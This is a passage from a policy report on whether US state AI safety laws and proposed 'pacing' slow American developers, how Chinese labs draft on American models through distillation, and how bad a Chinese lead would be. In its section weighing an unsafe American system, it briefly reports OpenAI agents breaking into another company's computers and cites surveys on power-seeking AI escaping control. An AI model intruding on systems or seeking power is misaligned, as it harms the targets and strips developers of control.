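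The early results are only weak evidence against even a larger effect. Developers had probably trained some of the models released in early 2026 before the law came into force. Other events, such as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and its later delay in training its next model, could also hide an effect of several days. The results do count against the prediction that a state safety law would suddenly and obviously slow developers.

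New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect by early December 2026, so these figures don't measure the combined burden of all three laws. The burden of SB 53 may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's choices about how to implement the law as still important a year after it passed.

### How could anyone measure the effect?

A good measurement would need a comparison group of similar developers that the law doesn't affect, and there is no obvious one. SB 53 applies to every American company that trains a large enough model, and developers below the threshold have less compute and fewer customers. Chinese developers are a poor substitute because they learn from American models, so a law that slowed American companies might slow them too. There are also so few frontier developers that one company's bad year could determine the result.

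Researchers could learn more from the companies' own records. For each model, they would need to know when training began and ended, when employees started using the model for research, when it was technically ready for release, and when it came out. They would also need to know which tasks held up each step, how many hours staff spent on them, and whether the company would have done the same work without the law. If lawyers spent a week on a report while engineers were still fixing the model, the report did not delay the release.

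Companies that oppose the laws would have a reason to exaggerate delays, so someone independent would have to check their records. Starting in 2028, the Illinois auditors will see much of the relevant material, but their job is to judge whether a company followed its framework, not to measure how long compliance took. California's annual reports, which begin in 2027, will summarize safety incidents and whistleblower complaints. The states could add a short question about delays to the documents they already require.

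Colorado's new law will be easier to study because most states have nothing like it. Researchers could survey similar businesses in Colorado and neighboring states before and after January 2027 to see whether AI use grows more slowly in Colorado. The survey would have to separate decisions the law covers, such as lending and hiring, from other uses. Slower growth in only the covered decisions would be good evidence that the law was responsible.

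## What would happen to the US lead if American developers slowed down?

After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Like most people who make the China argument, he seems to have assumed that Chinese developers would keep going at the same speed. But part of their progress comes from copying American developers, so if American progress slowed, they might slow down too, even if Beijing didn't want them to.

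### How Chinese developers draft

The best-known form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. American developers increasingly teach models to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training reinforces those that work. They now devote more than half of their computing resources to such methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer can avoid much of that computation by distilling a model that has already learned to solve the problems. It can also target specific skills by choosing what to ask the model, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

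Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to one campaign by Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and long tasks. In its view, Chinese developers have gained most from following American models in programming, where Chinese models are also closest to American ones.

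Waiting also saves money, because frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which sellers often offer for far less some months later. Knowing that something is possible also makes it easier to reproduce. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several laboratories likewise built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, o1.

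An American slowdown would give Chinese developers fewer new models and methods to copy, but it would not take away the chips they already use. Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that, according to the White House, Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand and data it had illicitly obtained from American laboratories to train Kimi K3.

### A formula for the lead

The following formula is this report's own simplification. It uses *L* and *d* as before, for the American lead and the American delay, and adds *k*, the share of that delay that drafting passes on to Chinese developers:

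new lead = *L* − *d* × (1 − *k*)

Suppose the lead is seven months, about Epoch AI's average since 2023, and American developers lose six months.

| Share of the delay passed on to China | New American lead |
|---|---|
| None | 1 month |
| Half | 4 months |
| All | 7 months |

The share would probably change. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would still have about seven months of American progress to learn from. They might close most of the gap at full speed before they noticed any shortage of new models. After that they would have to make new advances themselves, and *k* would rise.

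Hindustan Times reports a comparison of China to a water-skier towed by the United States. The skier can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the comparison is right, a complete six-month halt could erase nearly all of the US lead, but China would find it much harder to pull ahead than to catch up.

### How much does China depend on American models?

In December 2026, ChinaTalk tried to estimate how far behind China would be without drafting. It relied mainly on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), which reasoned in three steps:

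1. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

This leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measures. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting as a whole shortens the lag by slightly more than 6.5 months, because it includes more than distillation, and concludes that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

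The third step has the weakest support. IFP calibrated it against scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The examples came from DeepSeek's own most powerful model, so although the result shows that distillation works, it is little help in estimating how much of a large Chinese model's performance comes from distilling Claude or ChatGPT.

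The other steps are uncertain as well. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American compute advantage at nine to one. On IFP's scale, that would correspond to a lead of only about ten months, so drafting would explain three or four months of China's progress instead of six or seven. ChinaTalk also estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than public releases suggest, because American labs hold models back. If the true lead is nine months and China would be 13 months behind without drafting, drafting explains only four months of China's progress.

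Saif Khan, a Washington researcher, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. This agrees with IFP's figure, but Khan also writes for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more skeptical. It says most distillation is a fairly benign way of cleaning up existing data, which developers could do with many different models, and calls the impact of the campaigns Anthropic reported "very mixed".

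Anthropic says China is close behind the US in AI because of its talent, loopholes in export controls, and distillation of American models. If talent is the main reason, an American slowdown would have less effect on China.

Recent events may provide better evidence. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it doesn't expect the defenses to hold indefinitely. The Commerce Department restricted rented chips around the same time. Ahmed writes that Zhipu AI has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips and that DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the limits on distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, they will look more likely to depend on the United States, but it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible.

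These figures estimate how many months drafting has been worth. None of them directly measures *k*, the share of a future delay that would reach China. One half is a reasonable middle value for *k*, but a quarter or three quarters would also be consistent with the evidence.

### Limits on compute or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In the first, the government or the companies limit what goes into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

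A developer that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a sixteenfold compute advantage gives a 13-month lead, halving a developer's compute would set it back by a little over three months. This assumes that its compute keeps growing afterwards, since a limit fixed at today's level would set it back further every year.

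The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published some of the most detailed proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest, for example, making companies devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving customers and 25 percent to safety research whose code and results they publish. Another option is to bar companies from using a new model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ends. Lifland and colleagues expect such rules to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

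Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting work that improves capabilities to 15 percent of a company's compute, down from 64 percent at their example company. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress they expect once AI automates AI research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a smaller measure, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day version. It has also delayed a training run by six weeks, but in Lifland's model this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's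 other research continued.

The table applies the formula to these estimates, starting from a lead of seven months.

| Measure | Estimated American delay | Lead if none of the delay reaches China | Lead if half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run delayed by six weeks | 2–3 days | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| 14-day waiting period | 2–4 weeks | 6–6.5 months | 6.5–7 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 2–5 months | 2–5 months | 4.5–6 months |
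| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | About 12 months | China 5 months ahead | 1 month |

The first two measures would preserve nearly all of the US lead even if Chinese developers did not slow down. The longer waiting period could erase most of it. Under the cap, the United States would avoid falling behind only if Chinese developers lost at least five months while American ones lost twelve, so anyone who wants the United States to adopt it alone is relying heavily on drafting, in which Chinese developers slow down because American ones do.

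All four delays come from one forecasting group, which wants a much longer slowdown than any of these. Lifland calls the estimates for the longer waiting period highly uncertain and thinks the one for the delayed training run is slightly too low.

Parrack has a different reason for thinking the United States has room to slow down. He considers its advantage in compute more important than its lead of a few months in research. By his figures, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of progress. The American laboratory could therefore move some compute to safety and still keep up with the Chinese one.

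The United States would also have compute to spare for other work. Suppose it has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses and the military, 17 times China's remaining half unit.

Parrack adds that pacing might delay developers less than it appears to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. This is plausible, but one company's bad year is not enough to show that slowing down would save time overall.

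He also considers the case where China pools its compute and the United States does not. By his figures, four Chinese laboratories of equal size would together have more compute than the leading American one. His argument also depends on export controls. In 2026, American officials approved chip sales that would have reduced the advantage he relies on if Beijing had let the chips in.

### Holding finished models back

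In the second scenario, American developers keep improving their models but test each one for longer before releasing it. Washington has already considered a similar measure, the 90-day review in Trump's May draft. ChinaTalk doesn't call longer testing pacing, because capabilities inside the labs would grow as fast as before.

Suppose drafting puts China six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American developers wait an extra six months to release every model. The best public American models would be six months older than otherwise. But Chinese developers would also have nothing newer to learn from, so the gap between the two countries' public models might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, which includes unreleased American models, to stay the same or even widen. On IFP's figures, it could widen from 6.5 months to about 13, which is how far behind China would be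 without distillation.

This is the best case for the claim that the United States can regulate without losing its lead, but it depends on keeping unreleased models secret. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or algorithms, and says frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state. Delaying a release by six months would give spies six more months to steal a model that is ahead of anything on the market. Parrack wants to use the time gained from pacing to improve security, but a hold on releases alone wouldn't slow the laboratories down.

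Delaying a model's public release would also do less for safety than limiting research. Testers would have longer to find faults, but the company could meanwhile use the model to build a more dangerous successor. A waiting period before internal use would address that problem but reduce the US lead. ChinaTalk notes that the government could combine the two approaches.

### Lost revenue

Pausing releases would cost American companies money. If they then bought fewer chips, the United States would lose some of the compute advantage that lets it slow down and still stay ahead. ChinaTalk accepts that the companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. Many customers who were waiting for the next American model would presumably keep using the current one.

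Chinese competition is already strong at the cheaper end of the market. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that American models' share of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, fell from around 70 percent to about 30 percent in a year. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while GPT-5.5 costs $5. The column acknowledges that share of text is not the same as share of revenue, and that American companies still dominate the premium segment.

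A cap on research could affect revenue differently. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. The company would have older models to sell but far more capacity to run them.

### Chinese innovation

Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries, especially methods that get more out of scarce chips. If these discoveries explain most of their progress, an American slowdown would do little to slow that progress. ChinaTalk is unconvinced, citing an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch that there is little reason to expect laboratories with less compute to find better algorithms faster, since those with more can run more experiments. Chinese discoveries also spread to American laboratories.

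Distillation may instead hold Chinese laboratories back. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. But a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to "truly surpass" American models.

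If Zhang is right, a shortage of new American models could push Chinese companies into more original research. They might fall behind at first and become stronger competitors later. The formula can't represent this, because in it, losing American models only slows Chinese companies down. Nobody knows how well these companies would do without a leader to follow, though DeepSeek has already produced important efficiency methods. The same article quotes an unnamed source saying DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

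### How long could the United States slow down alone?

According to the formula, a seven-month American delay would erase a seven-month lead if Chinese developers weren't delayed at all, and a 14-month delay would erase it if they were delayed half as much. A pause of several years would erase any plausible lead unless Chinese developers slowed down almost as much.

Some of the strongest supporters of a pause agree. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". He still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American developers resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing.

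Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position. He sees more promise in pacing, because a government could speed up development when it was comfortable with security and slow it down when progress threatened to overwhelm institutions. But he warns that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed version if they are rushed.

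The timing of a slowdown also matters. The formula counts every month of progress equally, but a delay just before automated research sped up progress could greatly reduce the US lead. If progress became five times as fast, the first developer to reach that point would gain four months of present-day progress on its rivals in a single month. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research but are less sure how much this would accelerate capabilities. If it did, China would probably gain less than the United States, because it has much less compute to run automated researchers.

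### A pause that China joins

Pause AI's proposed treaty would avoid these problems. If China slowed down exactly as much as the United States, *k* would equal 1 and the lead would stay at seven months however long the pause lasted. The group argues, in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that China should want such a treaty if it guarantees that other nations will stop and has sufficient enforcement. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would also have the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" and calls its methods for preventing cheating "pretty far-out".

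Any such treaty would need a way to find out what each country uses its chips for. Larsen and Dean describe how this could work inside a company. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify each by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. The log has to cover every chip, because otherwise a developer could obey the limit on some and hide the rest.

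Extending this to two rival governments would be much harder. Inspectors would have to account for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad as well as those in China. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, inspectors who visited only Chinese data centers would have missed it. The two governments would also need to agree on which research improves capabilities, and Larsen and Dean admit they have no crisp definition even for American companies. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the science of verification as "nascent" and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

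China may not want a treaty. Its Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's call for pacing as "fearmongering". The Brussels Times points out that a mutual slowdown would freeze the race while the United States was ahead, just as China's faster growth in electricity supply was starting to give it an advantage. China's drafting behind American developers also makes bargaining harder, because if the United States slowed down first and China fell no further behind, Beijing would already have a slower rival without having promised anything in return.

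Leicht and Singer think China's refusal probably reflects its current relations with the United States and may not be permanent. Its position could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. The United States would have to change its position too. Leicht and Singer wrote in September that Trump was not interested in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

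## What would it mean for China to win, and how bad would it be?

If American developers slow down and Beijing refuses to join them, China may take the lead. The China argument's fourth premise is that this would be worse than the harm a slowdown or safety law prevents. Whether that is true depends on what China would win, and people who make the argument mean at least three different things by "winning."

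### Three meanings of winning

By "China will win," some people mean that China would be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note. According to Transformer, Biden officials restricted chip exports partly because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

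Others take "winning" to mean that China would make better use of AI in its economy and armed forces. Prasad and Welch base much of their case on the Second World War, when Germany and Japan began with superior forces but the Allies overwhelmed them with greater industrial capacity. America could build so many tanks and planes partly because it already had a large car industry. By this reasoning, the country whose factories and businesses gain most from AI would be stronger in a long war, even if it did not have the best model. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) likewise says that America "wins the AI era" by getting AI into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms.

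Winning can also mean supplying the world's AI. Trump's AI Action Plan, as Arbel and Tokson quote it, predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will write the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength. A supplier has power over its customers. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* advises other countries to make sure they can switch to non-American models, although it says depending on America is far wiser than depending on China.

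People who use the China argument often warn about losing a race to superintelligence but cite evidence about market share. Kimi K3 was cheap, popular and free to download, which suggests that China could supply much of the world's AI. David Sacks cited it as a reason not to make American developers get approval for frontier models. Yet Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If Krishnan is right, what China would do with superintelligence does not justify rejecting safety rules today.

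The Action Plan has the same problem. It promises dominance through a large ecosystem but compares the contest to the space race, which had a clear end. Even some hawks find the administration vague about the threat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who believe Beijing wants to overturn the international order, complain that the plan mentions China only twice and never discusses its political goals.

The three kinds of victory do support one another, as defenders of the argument can point out, because sales pay for research and better models make adoption easier. But these links take years to have much effect, so delaying one model by a few weeks would hardly change who supplies the world with AI.

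### Could a lead be decisive?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expects AI to produce superintelligence about a year after it can do the work of AI researchers. He expects superintelligence to then speed up every field of science and technology, including weapons. If China built superintelligence first, it might be able to establish a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

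Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such a victory, since a country that can destroy its attacker is very hard to conquer. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways some analysts think superintelligence could remove this obstacle. It might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that nothing could get through.

The plan for an "entente" of democracies in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* also depends on a large lead. Authoritarian governments would accept the coalition's terms only if they could neither match its armies nor do without its technology. If a large lead could let democracies force a country to change its form of government, it could presumably let an authoritarian state do the same, which helps explain why Amodei fears a Chinese lead.

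The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the plan fundamentally flawed and bad for American security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Rendall and colleagues object more specifically to Aschenbrenner's version, which they say seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses.

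Arbel and Tokson deny that a lead would be decisive. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, so a country could make its military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Anyone who wants to win in that sense should say so openly, because it means a war of domination.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that leads in AI don't last, because knowledge leaks. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind its reasoning model o1 secret, but DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that American leads in stealth aircraft, and Western leads in the most advanced chip-making machines, have lasted for decades. They say those leads lasted because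 they depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper.

This explanation is persuasive for AI models, but a lead in AI also depends on chips, which are much harder to copy. It also leaves open the question of self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI systems would produce exponential growth, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. They conclude that a rival that started the same process would soon catch up.

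Even a short lead might matter. If self-improvement made progress five times as fast, a developer six months ahead would have an advantage equal to two and a half years of progress at today's rate. That might still not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that hackers could reach.

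This applies to American weapons too. Anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would be decisive has to explain how China would neutralize America's nuclear submarines. Aschenbrenner could be right that superintelligence would find a way, but that is much less certain than the rhetoric about winning suggests.

Economic leads are even easier to reverse. AI products have few network effects, meaning that customers gain little from other people using the same product, so they can switch when a cheaper or better one appears. Arbel and Tokson therefore consider an American lead worth having in the same way as a lead in any other industry. That would justify some effort to protect the lead, but the costs and benefits of doing so would still need to be weighed as usual.

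### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive account of its national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer describes it as a plan to spread AI across industries, with the economy and demographic problems as the most urgent priorities. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not pooled the country's compute in one project, and Chinese developers invest a small fraction of what American ones do. In 2026, Beijing restricted imports of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips that a government racing to superintelligence would presumably have wanted.

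Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. American companies are pursuing AGI even though Washington has not centralized compute either. Chinese companies may invest less because they lack chips and money rather than ambition. Beijing's restrictions on chip imports show that it puts self-sufficiency ahead of speed over the next few years, but it might still want superintelligence in the long run.

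Several Chinese executives say they want AGI. Zilan Qian reports in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has described three routes to AGI his company is betting on. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, expects AI to keep improving itself through contact with the physical world. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), imagines a model with "hands and feet" that acts in the world, learns from the results and modifies itself. Zhang said this in an interview shortly before his company's stock offering, so he had a reason to sound ambitious.

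The government has also shown some interest. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, it said China would explore ways to develop 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Transformer calls the wording cautious and noncommittal. Qian thinks the term now means AGI, because the plan lists general-purpose models separately, but she notes that the plan's executive summary omits it. In April 2025, the scientist Zheng Nanning, who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping.

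Qian concludes that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. Many of the Chinese scientists she quotes expect AGI to require robots that learn from the physical world. That approach would take much longer than the American plan of having AI write the code for its own successor, and it would suit a country with many factories and few advanced chips.

However, she warns against relying on official language, because Chinese laboratories may be working on self-improvement without calling it that. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute said in September 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into training and had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese developers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. These are the developers'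 own claims, but *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (South China Morning Post, 2026) also describes Chinese developers as trying to close the gap in self-improvement.

The China argument could hold even if Beijing is not racing. A Chinese company could develop a dangerous model for commercial reasons, and the government could then take control of it. But Beijing's limited interest counts against the claim that China is racing toward the same goal and that every month matters. It also suggests that the Chinese government might still be persuaded for or against pursuing superintelligence.

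### The case for fearing Chinese leadership

People who fear a Chinese lead have good reasons. Many dictatorships have fallen when soldiers, police and officials refused to obey. If AI replaced them, as Anthropic warns it might, a government could watch everyone at once and might never lose power. Chinese citizens, unlike American voters, can't vote out a leader who misuses AI. With a large enough lead, Beijing could also impose its rule or its censorship on other countries.

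Hoping that China will become more liberal is a weak plan. Dodge and Hochberg point out that after the Cold War, American leaders expected economic reform to bring political freedom in China, and it did not. Lohn (2026) told the commission that proposed the AGI program that the Chinese Communist Party seems to regard hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology, and also mentioned the Volt Typhoon intrusions into critical infrastructure. With better AI, the Chinese government could do far more damage of this kind.

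A Chinese lead might also make accidents more likely. Few leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025, and the tests China requires for chatbots focus on political and social content. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, James Pethokoukis (2026) asks Americans to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI system in late 2022. Most would surely have found that alarming, even if they did not believe in superintelligence.

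The most serious of these harms depend on China gaining a decisive lead. If Chinese companies merely sold more AI than American ones, other countries might face censored products, spying and pressure from Beijing, but they could still change suppliers. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence would also be dangerous, because it could help a dictator take power inside the United States. Amodei shares part of this concern. According to The Decoder, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

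### Weighing it against an unsafe American system

An American AI system that escaped control could harm as many people as a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least a 50 percent chance of emerging by 2043. Such estimates are guesses, and not every system that seeks power would cause a catastrophe. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, so the concern is no longer purely theoretical.

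Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hegseth gave no figures, but a simple calculation shows what someone must believe to apply his view to superintelligence.

Let *w* be the chance that the United States builds superintelligence first, and *r* the chance that whoever builds it loses control. Count the harm from losing control as 1, and let *v* be the harm from a superintelligence that China does control. Ignoring other costs and benefits, the expected harm is:

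*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)*v*

Suppose *w* is 80 percent, *r* is 10 percent, and abandoning safety measures would raise *w* to 90 percent. These numbers are invented. The table shows how much extra risk of losing control would cancel the benefit.

| Harm of Chinese control, compared with losing control | Largest extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 0.9 percentage points |
| Half as bad | 4.7 percentage points |
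| Equally bad | 10 percentage points |

Someone who considers permanent Chinese domination as bad as human extinction could therefore accept a lot of extra risk, but only because racing raises America's chance of winning by ten points. If a safety law lowered that chance by only one point, and Chinese domination would be half as bad as losing control of AI, the law would be worthwhile as long as it cut the risk of losing control by more than about half a point.

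A defender of the argument can object that China would be more likely to lose control of its AI. Doubling that risk to 20 percent raises the middle figure in the table only from 4.7 to 5.3 points. The result depends far more on how bad Chinese control would be and how much the policy affects who wins.

The fourth premise is therefore plausible if the proposal is a long pause by the United States alone, which could lose its lead and might reduce the risk only a little if China carried on. The premise is much harder to defend if the proposal is a law that delays developers by a few days. The argument also works only if a lead would be decisive. If China could win only a larger share of the market, *v* would be tiny compared with the harm from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

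### Does racing increase the danger?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous because a country might lose the race, the race might cause a war, or the winner might lose control of what it had built. Careless development is faster, so a race favors developers who take risks. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety.

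Even Eric Schmidt, who opposed the 2023 pause, has warned in a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the example above, if Chinese control would be half as bad as losing control, racing would not be worth an additional ten percentage points of risk even if it guaranteed an American victory.

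War is a danger partly because governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might overestimate their chances. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would readily attack a nuclear power over AI research, but they think the danger would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves. They also expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Prasad and Welch also fear a war over Taiwan, but they think an American lead would deter Xi from starting one.

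Abiri makes a related argument that deregulation would make America less secure even if it stayed ahead of China. In the near term, he thinks, removing safeguards makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. Later, AI could guide small groups through making biological weapons, and governments would have dismantled the checks that might stop them. In the long run, countries racing to AGI would deploy systems they could not control.

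Abiri also argues that moving faster gains the United States very little, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Percentage gaps on such rankings are a poor measure of time, and later measurements still put China several months behind. Rapid copying also weakens his own case, because if capabilities spread within months, an American safety law cannot keep bioweapon knowledge out of Chinese models for long. The law could still give governments several months to prepare, which is useful but not real protection.

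These arguments show that a race is bad for everyone, but they do not show that one country can end it by slowing down alone. If Chinese developers carried on, the United States would have given up some of its lead and many of the dangers would remain. China's response therefore matters, and American rhetoric may influence it. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai shortly after Trump's Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

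### Rules that protect the lead

Some safety rules could help the United States stay ahead, especially rules that make it harder to steal a model's weights (its trained parameters). A thief could then run the model without paying to train it. An opinion article carried by The Greek Courier (2025) quotes a State Department-commissioned report, which found that many technical staff at frontier laboratories privately considered their labs' security inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. The article calls on the federal government to encourage high security standards.

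Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to move fast, agrees about security. He argues that American safety work will be mostly irrelevant if another country steals an AGI's weights, because the thief need not take the same precautions. If he is right, a binding security standard would help with both safety and competition with China, and opponents of regulation would need a different argument against it.

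Preventing misuse can also serve both aims. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports that Anthropic found foreign actors, some based in China, using Claude for cyber operations, surveillance and weapons development. Requiring every developer to look for such customers would deny China some of the benefits of American models. Monitoring can also detect distillation, which often involves large numbers of fraudulent accounts.

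Abiri goes further and claims that well-designed regulation often speeds up innovation, because clear rules reduce uncertainty. His evidence comes largely from other industries, especially from research on environmental rules. Ben Buchanan, an adviser to President Biden, made a similar claim in a discussion published by The Cipher Brief (2024), saying "you can go faster when you go safer". But he was mostly defending standards and other non-regulatory measures, so his remark is weak support for binding laws.

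Engineers also work more slowly when, for security, they need permission to see a model's weights, and a company that checks its customers will lose some of them. A developer might not accept these disadvantages if its competitors could avoid them, which is a reason to apply the same rule to all developers. Current state laws require large developers to describe their security but don't set a minimum standard.

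How tightly the United States should guard its AI models depends on what it is trying to win. If it wants to reach superintelligence first, the government should want the best models protected from theft. A government that wants American companies to supply the world's AI may instead want them to publish their weights, as Microsoft's letter recommends, but Chinese developers could then download those models and would not need to steal them.
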